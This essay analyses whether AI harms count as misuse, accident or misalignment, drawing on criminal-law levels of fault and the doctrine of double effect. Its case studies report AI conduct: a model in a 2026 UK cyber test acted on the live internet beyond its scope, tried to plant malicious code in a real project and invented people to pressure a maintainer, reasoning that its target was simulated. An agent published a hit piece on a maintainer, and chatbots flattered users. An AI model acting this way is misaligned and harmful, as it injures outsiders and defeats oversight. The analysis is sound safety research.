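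In the other trial, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Qi and colleagues took the shortfall of 0.522 as the degree of blameworthiness. This is a rougher use of the idea because they did not compare the combined result with a separately measured human-only result, and so attributed every departure from the reference grades to the new arrangement.

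In a human-only world, no AI would have taken over, so the model classes the disaster in Bob's case as avoidable and assigns responsibility to the AI systems and to whoever decided when they should consult a person. The model also scores the decision to deploy an AI system, which was Bob's, but lowers that score for any gain in efficiency. That makes sense for a hospital that accepts a few more errors to see many more patients. But Bob's gain is his own profit, and other people bear the loss, so the model would assign him less responsibility because of the benefit that tempted him.

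The model also assumes that the person and the AI system are both trying to get the right answer, and that the AI system fails by being overconfident. It does not cover a system with goals of its own. Qi and colleagues analyse one decision at a time and leave sequences of decisions to future research, whereas in Bob's case the AI systems make decisions for several hundred years after his single purchase.

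## What the person and the AI system knew and intended

Bob's purchase contributes to the disaster in the same way whether he hopes for the ruined future, expects it, half suspects it or has never thought about it. Most people would judge him very differently in these four cases, and the words "misuse" and "accident" should reflect the difference.

### Four levels of fault

Criminal lawyers in the United States have standard terms for such differences. The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, sets out four levels of fault. The table defines each level as it applies to a harmful result.

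| Level | The person's state of mind | A matching version of Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | Bob buys the system because he wants AI systems to end up with everything |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the conduct will cause the harm | Bob only wants a thriving firm, but he is practically certain that his purchase will ruin the future |
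| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | Bob thinks his purchase may well ruin the future, and he buys anyway |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but ought to be aware of it | Bob never reads the warnings that any careful buyer would have read |

A person who acts knowingly is nearly certain that harm will result, a reckless person is aware only of a risk, and a negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die isn't reckless, even though she is aware of the danger. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from ordinary standards, so a small lapse is not enough. Conduct that falls short of negligence involves no fault. For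 example, if the seller had hidden what the systems would do, and no reasonable buyer would have suspected it, Bob's purchase would be an innocent mistake.

For the most serious crimes, purpose and knowledge are usually treated the same. Under the Code, a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo is guilty of murder even if he hopes the passengers survive, just as he would be if he wanted them dead.

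During Grace's story, Bob moves up a level of culpability, from suspicion, which is recklessness at most, to knowledge. Competitors complicate this because the Code requires conduct to be a but-for cause of the result, meaning that the result would not have happened without it. If Bob has nine rivals, he can be practically certain that AI systems will take over whether or not he buys one, so he knows about the disaster without knowingly causing it. He would not have this defence if he were the only possible buyer.

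### Side effects and the doctrine of double effect

Moral philosophers were studying the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it long before the Code was drafted. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, concerns acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. In the doctrine's usual form, such an act is permissible only if it is not wrong in itself, the agent does not aim at the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad.

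A standard example compares two pilots. One bombs an arms factory and foresees that the blast will also kill children in the school next door. The other bombs a school to break the enemy's will to fight. Both are sure that children will die, so under the Code's definitions both cause the deaths at least knowingly. But only the second pilot needs the deaths for the plan to work. The first would be relieved to learn that the children were away that day.

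Bob resembles the pilot over the factory. Buying business software is not wrong in itself. He doesn't aim at the ruined future, and if the AI systems failed to take over, he would have lost nothing he wanted. The ruin can hardly be his means either, since it comes centuries after his profits. But he lacks a good enough reason, because a better life for himself doesn't justify the loss of everything that people might have done with the universe. So on this doctrine Bob did wrong even though he did not intend the harm.

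It seems fair to call Bob's harm a side effect, though the line between a means and a side effect can be hard to draw. In an example Philippa Foot gave in 1967, cave explorers are trapped behind a fat man stuck in the only exit. If they blow him out of the way with dynamite, they can't plausibly claim that they merely foresaw his death. Someone could make a similar argument about Bob, because his system makes the firm thrive by gathering resources and influence, and the ruined future is what this gathering adds up to if it goes on long enough. But several centuries and many other people's decisions separate Bob's success from the end of human control, while nothing similar separates the explosion from the man's death.

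That is enough to exclude Bob from a strict definition of misuse such as Grace's, which requires people who wanted the bad outcome. Bob didn't want it, though he preferred it to a struggling business. Shah and colleagues are less clear, because they describe misuse in two ways. In the first, a user intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm. If "intentionally" applies only to the instruction, this includes Bob, because he certainly meant to set the system to work. In the second, the user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which excludes him.

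Bob's case doesn't fit "accident" any better. Under Grace's definition, an accident results from error, and Bob made none. He correctly judged what the system would do for him and to everyone else, and he got what he wanted.

### The dispute over "accident"

In January 2023 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected to both "accident" and "misuse" as labels for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) expected companies to deploy AI recklessly, as he thinks people will with any unregulated technology that can badly hurt outsiders. He argued that calling a resulting disaster an accident would excuse the researchers and companies who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. But "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world,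 and hardly anybody wants that. Most people, he wrote, are just somewhat selfish and will trade some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, which comes close to describing Bob.

Most of the disagreement in the comments was about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, saw no reason the word should absolve anyone, since people are often blamed for accidents. He imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally crashes through the front door of a shop. He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

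Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that calling harm from a deployed product an "accident" does not imply that nobody is to blame. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. He said "structural", by contrast, suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of a technology. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push developers to be careless.

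Different fields use the word "accident" differently. One commenter noted that aviation specialists call any unplanned loss an accident, although they take the risk of crashes very seriously. Another reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it makes a collision sound like nobody's fault. Byrnes eventually accepted that some readers take the word as an excuse, and promised to add a few words of clarification for them.

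Byrnes and Shah seem right that an accident can be somebody's fault. But in all their examples someone ran a risk or overlooked one, and nobody went ahead knowing that the harm would happen. The driver with his eyes shut is reckless, but he does not expect to hit the shop. Krueger's reply to Byrnes, that a known side effect is not an accident, therefore still holds. The man who bombed the aircraft for the insurance money did not kill its passengers by accident. In ordinary usage, "accident" covers negligence and much recklessness, but not harm that a person knew they would cause. If Bob merely suspected that the harm would happen, it might still be called an accident, but not if he knew.

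Krueger also asked whether intending a disaster means seeking it or only being able to predict it. Byrnes preferred to classify by whether the AI system does what its designers specifically intended or does things they never wanted, which he saw as a fairly solid distinction. He would call every bad result of unwanted behaviour an accident, however reckless the people were. Rob Bensinger, another participant, would count even a failed bid for dictatorship as an accident if the would-be dictator's AI was misaligned. Krueger thought Byrnes's distinction was less solid than it looked, because people's intentions leave many outcomes unspecified.

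Byrnes still agreed with him that harms don't divide well into misuse and accident. In his example, generals on both sides of a war ask their AI systems to help them win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Each system did what its designers wanted, and there may be no bad actors on either side.

One commenter proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence" as a replacement. Bensinger objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for someone else. He preferred to talk about the properties of the AI system, which don't depend on how anybody feels. That is sensible advice for an engineer looking for a fault in a system, but it helps less with Bob, who could have bought the same system in complete ignorance.

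### What counts as knowledge in an AI system

Two years after this exchange, Shah was lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that separates misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knew. Shah and colleagues also have a more precise test, based on the reasons for the harm. They class harm as misalignment if the reasons are intrinsic, meaning present in the AI system or its training, and as a mistake if the reasons are extrinsic, meaning they lie in surroundings that nobody told the system about.

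In their example, a system overloads a power line that needs maintenance. If nobody had told the system that the line needed maintenance, the reason is extrinsic and the outage is a mistake. If the maintenance records were available, but the system had learned in training to skip such records because it scored better when it worked faster, the reason is intrinsic. The outage would then count as misalignment, even if the system had never represented the danger to itself.

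This is a very broad notion of knowing, as Shah and colleagues admit. It includes a system with an "instinctive" bias. It also includes a system that, because of its training, honestly believes that some harmful action is good and that its developers are wrong, even if it hides nothing. The grouping is reasonable for a developer choosing a remedy, because in all these cases something about the model has to change. Telling the power-grid system about one worn-out line won't help much if it ignores maintenance records in general.

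But the test has no equivalent of the four levels of fault. One system might plan to black out a city, another might accept blackouts in order to improve efficiency, and a third might overlook old cables. All three could count as misaligned, although in people we would call these purpose, knowledge and perhaps negligence. We need these distinctions to predict what a system will do next. If an engineer blocks its first attempt, the system that plans a blackout will look for another way, unlike the one that overlooks old cables.

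The test also doesn't specify how thoroughly a system should look for relevant information. If the power-grid system could have searched a database containing the maintenance records but didn't, the outage is due partly to the system and partly to its surroundings. For people, courts ask what a reasonable person would have found out. There is no agreed standard for a reasonable AI system, and people will presumably expect more as systems improve.

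Another difficulty is that a system may have information and fail to act on it. A test that went wrong in the summer of 2026 is a reason not to assume that a model knows something just because it answers correctly when asked.

### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure hacking skill. From July 25 to 28, agents built on seven models were supposed to find a protected piece of data. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations because of its ability to find security flaws.

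According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs combined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs out of 43 because it counts only Mythos 5.

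In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in an open-source project unrelated to the test, and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had chosen two of the conditions that made this possible. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off developers' usual filters against dangerous uses, in order to measure the models' full ability. Another condition was a mistake, a faulty prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more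 likely to overstep, but the faulty prompt can't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped despite having the instructions it needed.

According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic says that the model had no goals of its own in this incident and stayed focused on the assigned task. The doctrine of double effect still distinguishes its conduct from Bob's, because the model's plan depended on fooling the maintainer, while Bob's profits don't depend on the ruin of the future. The model's deception was therefore a means rather than a side effect. It is less clear whether the model believed the maintainer was a real person.

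An excerpt of the agent's reasoning during the test, published in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, shows it concluding that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real. Yet it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### What the replays found

AISI and Anthropic each went back to the transcripts and published their findings on October 23. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer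 was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the outside world, or asked it direct questions.

With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its conduct did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

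Anthropic's figures look more encouraging, but they measure the effect of a warning that Anthropic gave before the attack began. Infobae reports that this warning, about real people, cut the share of replays in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%.

| Who ran the replays | When the model resumed | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | Started it in 83% of replays |
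| Anthropic | Before the attack | A warning that it could harm real people | Started it in 13% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Nothing | Stopped by its own choice in 2% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped by its own choice in 5% |
| AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications | Continued in all 25 replays |
| AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

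The timing probably accounts for most of the difference between the two sets of results. At the point where AISI's replays began, the model had already acted against the maintainer and had notes describing a plan in progress. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model becomes convinced by its own progress notes that its approach is sound. The table also shows that, at the same late stage, none of 16 factual clarifications stopped the attack, while an instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 cases. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the model may have been more responsive to instructions than to information about the victim.

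If correct answers to direct questions count as knowledge, Mythos 5 knew and attacked anyway. But a model answering a question in a replay is not in the same position as one in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had received no evidence for this.

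Its arguments were often poor. When it saw signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI planted by the testers, although plenty of human programmers use such tools. It argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from the same company. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model is more likely to accept a conclusion if it helps finish the task.

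The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person and a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which answer was correct.

If Mythos 5 were a human defendant, the Model Penal Code would treat it as knowing a fact if it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true, unless it actually believed otherwise. This rule prevents people from escaping liability by avoiding confirmation of what they suspect, but it does not cover someone who has talked themselves into a sincere mistake, as motivated reasoning would lead a person to do. A lawyer might then settle on recklessness. The classification is clearer under the intrinsic-reasons test. A habit of reasoning towards whatever permits the task to continue is a feature of the model, so the harm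 it leads to is misalignment, however sincere the belief. Whether anyone can properly blame a model for that harm is a separate question.

It would be different if people had planted the false belief. Anthropic found four other incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models reached real targets. The instructions in those evaluations said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. That misinformation is much closer to an extrinsic reason. Even so, Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in one of those incidents Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after it had seen evidence that they were real.

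Mythos 5 is an extreme case but not a unique one. In similar replays, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

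They also put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if those obstacles were removed. Opus 5's reasoning was mainly that attacking would be out of scope or harmful, which would still apply if attacking were easier.

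All of this evidence about the models' states of mind comes from their own written reasoning or answers to questions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify it. Newer models more often suspect that they are taking an alignment test, and may behave better for that reason alone.

### What the testers knew

The people at AISI are easier to classify because they have described their own decision. They knew they were giving capable hacking agents internet access without the usual filters. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. It did not anticipate that agents would use their access against real people. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Under the Code,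 AISI's awareness of the general risk points towards recklessness, while its failure to notice how large one part of that risk had become points towards negligence. Either would also require that the risk was unjustifiable and the lapse gross.

Outside experts disagree about how bad the lapse was. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI testing group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in August that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which fits the ordinary use of "accident" for harm that results from taking a risk.

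The lack of monitoring seems the hardest part to defend because, unlike internet access and disabled filters, it didn't make the test more informative. AISI learned of the attack only when its general security systems flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

The attack on the maintainer was not a jointly chosen outcome, although it superficially resembles Bob's case. People made a deliberate choice, an AI system did something they would not have endorsed, and the attack required both. But Bob accepts the harm itself for the sake of his business, and would go ahead even if he were certain of it. AISI accepted a chance of harm, which it had underestimated, to find out what dangerous models can do, and it stopped as soon as it saw what was happening. The attack would have been much closer to a jointly chosen outcome if AISI had read the transcripts on July 28 and started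 the next batch of runs with the same settings.

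## Whether an outcome can come from more than one set of values

We could know everything Bob and the AI system knew and intended and still not know whose values produced the outcome. Grace, whose post is subtitled "whose values are manifest?", answers that in cases like Bob's it may not make sense to pick one party. If she is right, some disasters can't be traced to a person alone or to an AI system alone.

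### Where the labels assume a single source

Grace defines misalignment as bad outcomes "wanted by AI (and not by its human creators)". The words in brackets exclude any outcome the creators also wanted. Suppose a government builds a military AI system to destroy an enemy's cities, and the system, for reasons of its own, wants the land cleared for data centres. The government and the system each want the destruction because of their own independent values, but under this definition the disaster is only misuse.

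The definition leaves more room for Bob's case to be both misalignment and misuse, because he bought his system and did not create it. If its makers never wanted a ruined future, the disaster is misalignment whatever Bob wanted. It is also misuse if accepting the ruin for profit counts as wanting it. The words in brackets rule out an overlap only when the person who wants the harm also built the system. Read strictly, Grace's definitions could therefore allow both labels in her own example, and her objection applies mainly to the habit of choosing one.

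Shah and colleagues write that their four areas of risk are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. They would address such a combination mainly by using the safeguards for each risk together, though they think some combinations may need safeguards of their own. Although they accept that a harm can have several sources, they judge both misuse and misalignment against one baseline, the developer's intent.

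That baseline works only if the developer has one intent. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies society-wide risks from AI by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were unified and deliberate. They point out that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when people build several AI systems with different objectives. One of their stories suggests that the same problem can arise inside a single company. X-corp uses an automated system that tests small changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to gain users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. Outside auditors find nothing because nobody can interpret the system.

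Shah and colleagues would presumably call this system misaligned at first, since nobody at X-corp set out to harm users. Once the managers have heard the complaints and left it running, it is harder to say that the harm goes against the developer's intent. The employees who complained don't endorse the harm, but the managers apparently tolerate it, so the label depends on whose intention counts as the company's, which is a question about group agents. If the managers' intention counts, the system stops being misaligned on the day they decide to tolerate the harm, even though the software hasn't changed.

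The baseline fails when a company sells a product for its harmful use, as it does when a developer sets out to hurt people. If the makers of Bob's system honestly advertised that his firm would thrive and that their systems would own everything in three hundred years, neither Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse nor their definition of misalignment would apply to the disaster, which Grace considered a mixture of the two.

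Using someone else's intent as the baseline would raise the same problem. Critch and Russell argue that any plan for AI to benefit society must treat the situation as a game with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. A system can be well aligned with one player and badly misaligned with another.

### The deal as a bargain

Some invented numbers make Grace's claim more exact. They measure how well each outcome satisfies each party's values.

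| Outcome | Bob | The AI system | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't buy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's favourite: the system works only for him | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The AI system's favourite: it ignores Bob and takes everything at once | 0 | 12 | −100 |
| The deal: Bob has a thriving firm and the AI system gets the future | 6 | 10 | −100 |

Bob gets 6 from the deal instead of 7 because the system holds back some of his profits for its own expansion. The system gets 10 instead of 12 because looking after Bob's firm uses resources it could have spent on businesses that are easier to run.

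If we consider only Bob and the AI system, the deal is a good compromise, though it is neither party's first choice. If an arbitrator gives Bob's score a weight of w and the AI system's score a weight of 1 − w, and adds them up, Bob's favourite outcome scores 7w + (1 − w), or 1 + 6w. The AI system's favourite scores 12(1 − w), or 12 − 12w. The deal scores 6w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 4w. The deal beats Bob's favourite if w is below 0.9 and the AI system's favourite if w is above 0.25, so it is the best outcome available for any weight between 0.25 and 0.9.

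An observer who assumed that a single agent had chosen the outcome could therefore describe an agent whose values fit it, but that agent would be neither Bob, whose own values give w = 1, nor the AI system, whose values give w = 0. The observer also couldn't tell from the deal which party had more influence, since weights of 0.3 and 0.8 lead to the same result, so there would be no basis for a verdict such as "60% misuse and 40% misalignment".

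The exact range means little, because there is no common unit for Bob's satisfaction and an AI system's. Doubling all the AI system's scores moves the range to between 0.4 and about 0.95, though the deal still wins across most of the possible weights. An outcome can also come from two sets of values without being a good compromise, since people do strike bad bargains, and those also depend on what both sides want. For example, if the deal had given Bob 3 and the AI system 5, it would not have won at any weight, and both parties would have done better on average by tossing a coin between their favourites.

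Bob's decision to buy comes from his values alone, as a sceptic might point out, since he compares 6 with 2 and buys. But the AI system's values determined what he was deciding between. If the system had shared his aims, Bob would have ended up with 7 by choosing in the same way, and nobody else would have lost anything. The sceptic could add that all trade works like this, since a loaf of bread changes hands because of what both the baker and the customer want. Grace would presumably agree, since her claim was about outcomes in general.

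In her story, Bob buys a product without negotiating with it, but competition for customers can have the same effect as bargaining. A system that chose its own favourite outcome would leave its owner with 0, less than the 2 he has without it, so an owner who understood this would not buy it. The systems that spread are those that give their owners enough to make them worth buying, and they can keep the rest.

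If the arbitrator includes the last column and adds up all three scores with equal weights, Bob's favourite comes to 8 and the deal comes to 16 minus whatever everyone else loses. The deal is worse if that loss is greater than 8, and in Grace's story it is far larger. The deal looks efficient only when the arbitrator leaves out the people it harms, most of whom are not yet born and so cannot object.

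### Whose values it satisfied and whose agreement it needed

Grace's word "manifest" could refer to the parties whose values an outcome satisfies or to those whose choices caused it. In Bob's case, these two groups differ slightly.

| Party | Did the outcome satisfy their values? | Did it need their agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Mostly | Yes, if he was the only possible buyer |
| The AI system | Mostly | It had to act on its values, but nobody asked it to agree |
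| The makers | They made a sale, and Grace doesn't say what else they wanted | Yes, they had to sell |
| Everyone else | No | No, though legislators could have banned the sale |

Satisfaction alone is weak evidence about where an outcome came from. Someone who admired 21st-century commerce but never bought or built anything would be delighted by a universe full of thriving firms, despite having had no part in creating it. People can also agree to a decision and dislike its outcome. If the makers believed their systems would serve humanity, they agreed to the sale but got a future they would have hated.

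Someone who wants to prevent a repetition needs to know both whose refusal would have stopped the deal and who would gladly make it again. The AI system is hard to classify on either question. Its values were satisfied, but other people gave it those values and put it to work, and consent normally requires being able to refuse. "They chose it together" therefore slightly overstates the AI system's part.

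### The MJ Rathbun case

The bargain takes both parties' values as fixed before they meet. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, and it is unclear how much of its hostility came from the person running it and how much came from the agent itself.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python graphing library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, citing a requirement that contributions come from people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, which dates the incident to February 11, the agent researched him and posted an article accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". In a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break. It published the article, which was about 1,100 words long, eight hours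 after it started.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were a few words long, and when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the agent reported negative feedback about the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally.

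The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents, and took its personality from a plain text file, which Shambaugh published. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down if it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The file also included an invitation to rewrite it as the agent learned who it was, as long as the agent told the user.

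Shambaugh considered several explanations and gave his own odds.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Source of the hostility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a combative file that the operator had largely written | 75%, together with the next row | The operator, through negligence or apathy |
| The agent acted alone, after its own edits had made the file combative | Included in the 75% | The agent's edits and whatever influenced them |
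| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator, deliberately |
| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% | That person |

The evidence that the agent acted alone is fairly good. It researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have, and the posts contained obvious factual errors of the kind AI systems make. It also later published an apology, which a troll would have had little reason to do. It is harder to tell who made the file combative. "Your a scientific programming God!" has a human spelling mistake, while other lines read like AI writing. The operator does not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech entered the file, or when they changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have been influenced by it. Shambaugh thinks the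 operator probably supplied several lines, the agent edited and added others, and the operator loosely supervised the result.

The attack was misuse if the operator ordered it, and misalignment is the natural label if the agent had edited itself into hostility. Shambaugh thinks a mixture of the two is most likely, and that has no natural label. The developer's intent doesn't help much, because it is unclear who the developer was. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and OpenClaw's standard personality file already included an invitation for agents to edit themselves. The AI Incident Database lists OpenClaw and Moltbook as the alleged developers, and an unknown person and the agent itself, MJ Rathbun, as the deployers.

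The file also contained conflicting values. The attack fitted the instruction not to back down, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule against being an asshole. The agent gave more weight to the instruction than to the rule, and neither the operator nor the agent need have written that priority into the file. It may have come from the training of whichever model was running at the time.

After the attack appeared, the operator left the agent running for six days and has not explained why. Shambaugh sees the delay in coming forward as evidence that the operator was behind the attack. Yet he also sees the post staying online after the agent's apology as a sign that nobody was supervising the agent. Both inferences are reasonable, but they support opposing conclusions, so the silence is weaker evidence of who started the attack than of how the operator behaved afterwards. By then the operator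 had heard about the negative feedback and could have switched the agent off. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to do so. If he is right, the operator acted like Bob during those six days, on a very small scale, by letting an AI system's harm continue for the sake of something they wanted. The agent made no further attacks, however, so the continuing harm came mainly from the original post.

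### How AI advice changes what people are willing to do

An AI system can also influence its user's values. A well-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how sycophancy affects people in a quarrel. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

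In the live experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour.

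| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering v. disapproving replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with replies presented as from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

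The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery lowered willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments compared a flattering adviser with a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic, so the experiments don't measure how far flattery moves someone from what they would have done without advice.

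The experiments show that the advice made a difference, since participants were randomly assigned to the kind of reply they received. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. The main ratings measured intentions, but participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel suggest that the effect went beyond intentions. About 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

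Participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return for advice. Developers train models partly to satisfy users, so users' liking for approval can make the models more flattering, which in turn makes users surer of themselves. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of misalignment. But a developer who leaves flattery in place, knowing that it brings customers back, is in much the same position as X-corp's managers. It would be difficult to say whether the flattery expresses the values of the model, the company or the customers.

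A small change in attitude can decide a large outcome when someone is close to changing their mind. Suppose Bob cares somewhat about the future, and knowing that he would ruin it lowers the deal's value to him by 5. The deal is then worth 1 to him, less than the 2 he gets by not buying. If a friendly assistant tells him that his plan sounds reasonable, and this shrinks the reduction from 5 to 3, the deal is worth 3 and he buys. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or consider their point of view. In Bob's case, the other people are everyone who will live in the next several centuries, and he is unlikely to hear their point of view unless the assistant raises it.

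### Whether the choice is still the person's own

Advice that changes someone's mind is often what they were looking for, so influence alone can't make a choice somebody else's. Manipulation is more serious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is concerned with assistants that subvert people's ability to reason, in ways that are not transparent and could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) considers a broader account, in which a person responds to an AI system and either doesn't deliberate rationally, has adopted a faulty state of mind or is under pressure from the system. The paper acknowledges that this account may be too broad, since it could include showing smokers pictures of what smoking does. It also reports the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that a manipulator need not be aware of intending to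 manipulate.

Flattery doesn't fit well with the standard example in *Alignment of Language Agents*, in which a person wants to do one thing and the AI system's goal is for them to do another. A flatterer encourages people to do what they were already inclined to do. But if flattery works by keeping the person from considering other people's interests, and the company gains a loyal customer, it comes close to the description in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. Baron's point would cover a model that flatters without planning to.

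Philosophers have long used manipulation to test compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* illustrates the view with Ruppert, who steals a car. Earlier events determined that he would, but he has reasons for stealing it and wants to be the kind of person who would steal it. He would respond to good reasons against it if they came up, and he can take moral considerations into account. For a compatibilist, that can be enough to make the theft his own free act.

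The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out the argument against this view. Someone could meet all such conditions because another person had manipulated them. On this argument, a manipulated person is not free or responsible, and someone whose actions are determined by the past is no different in any relevant respect, so that person is not free or responsible either.

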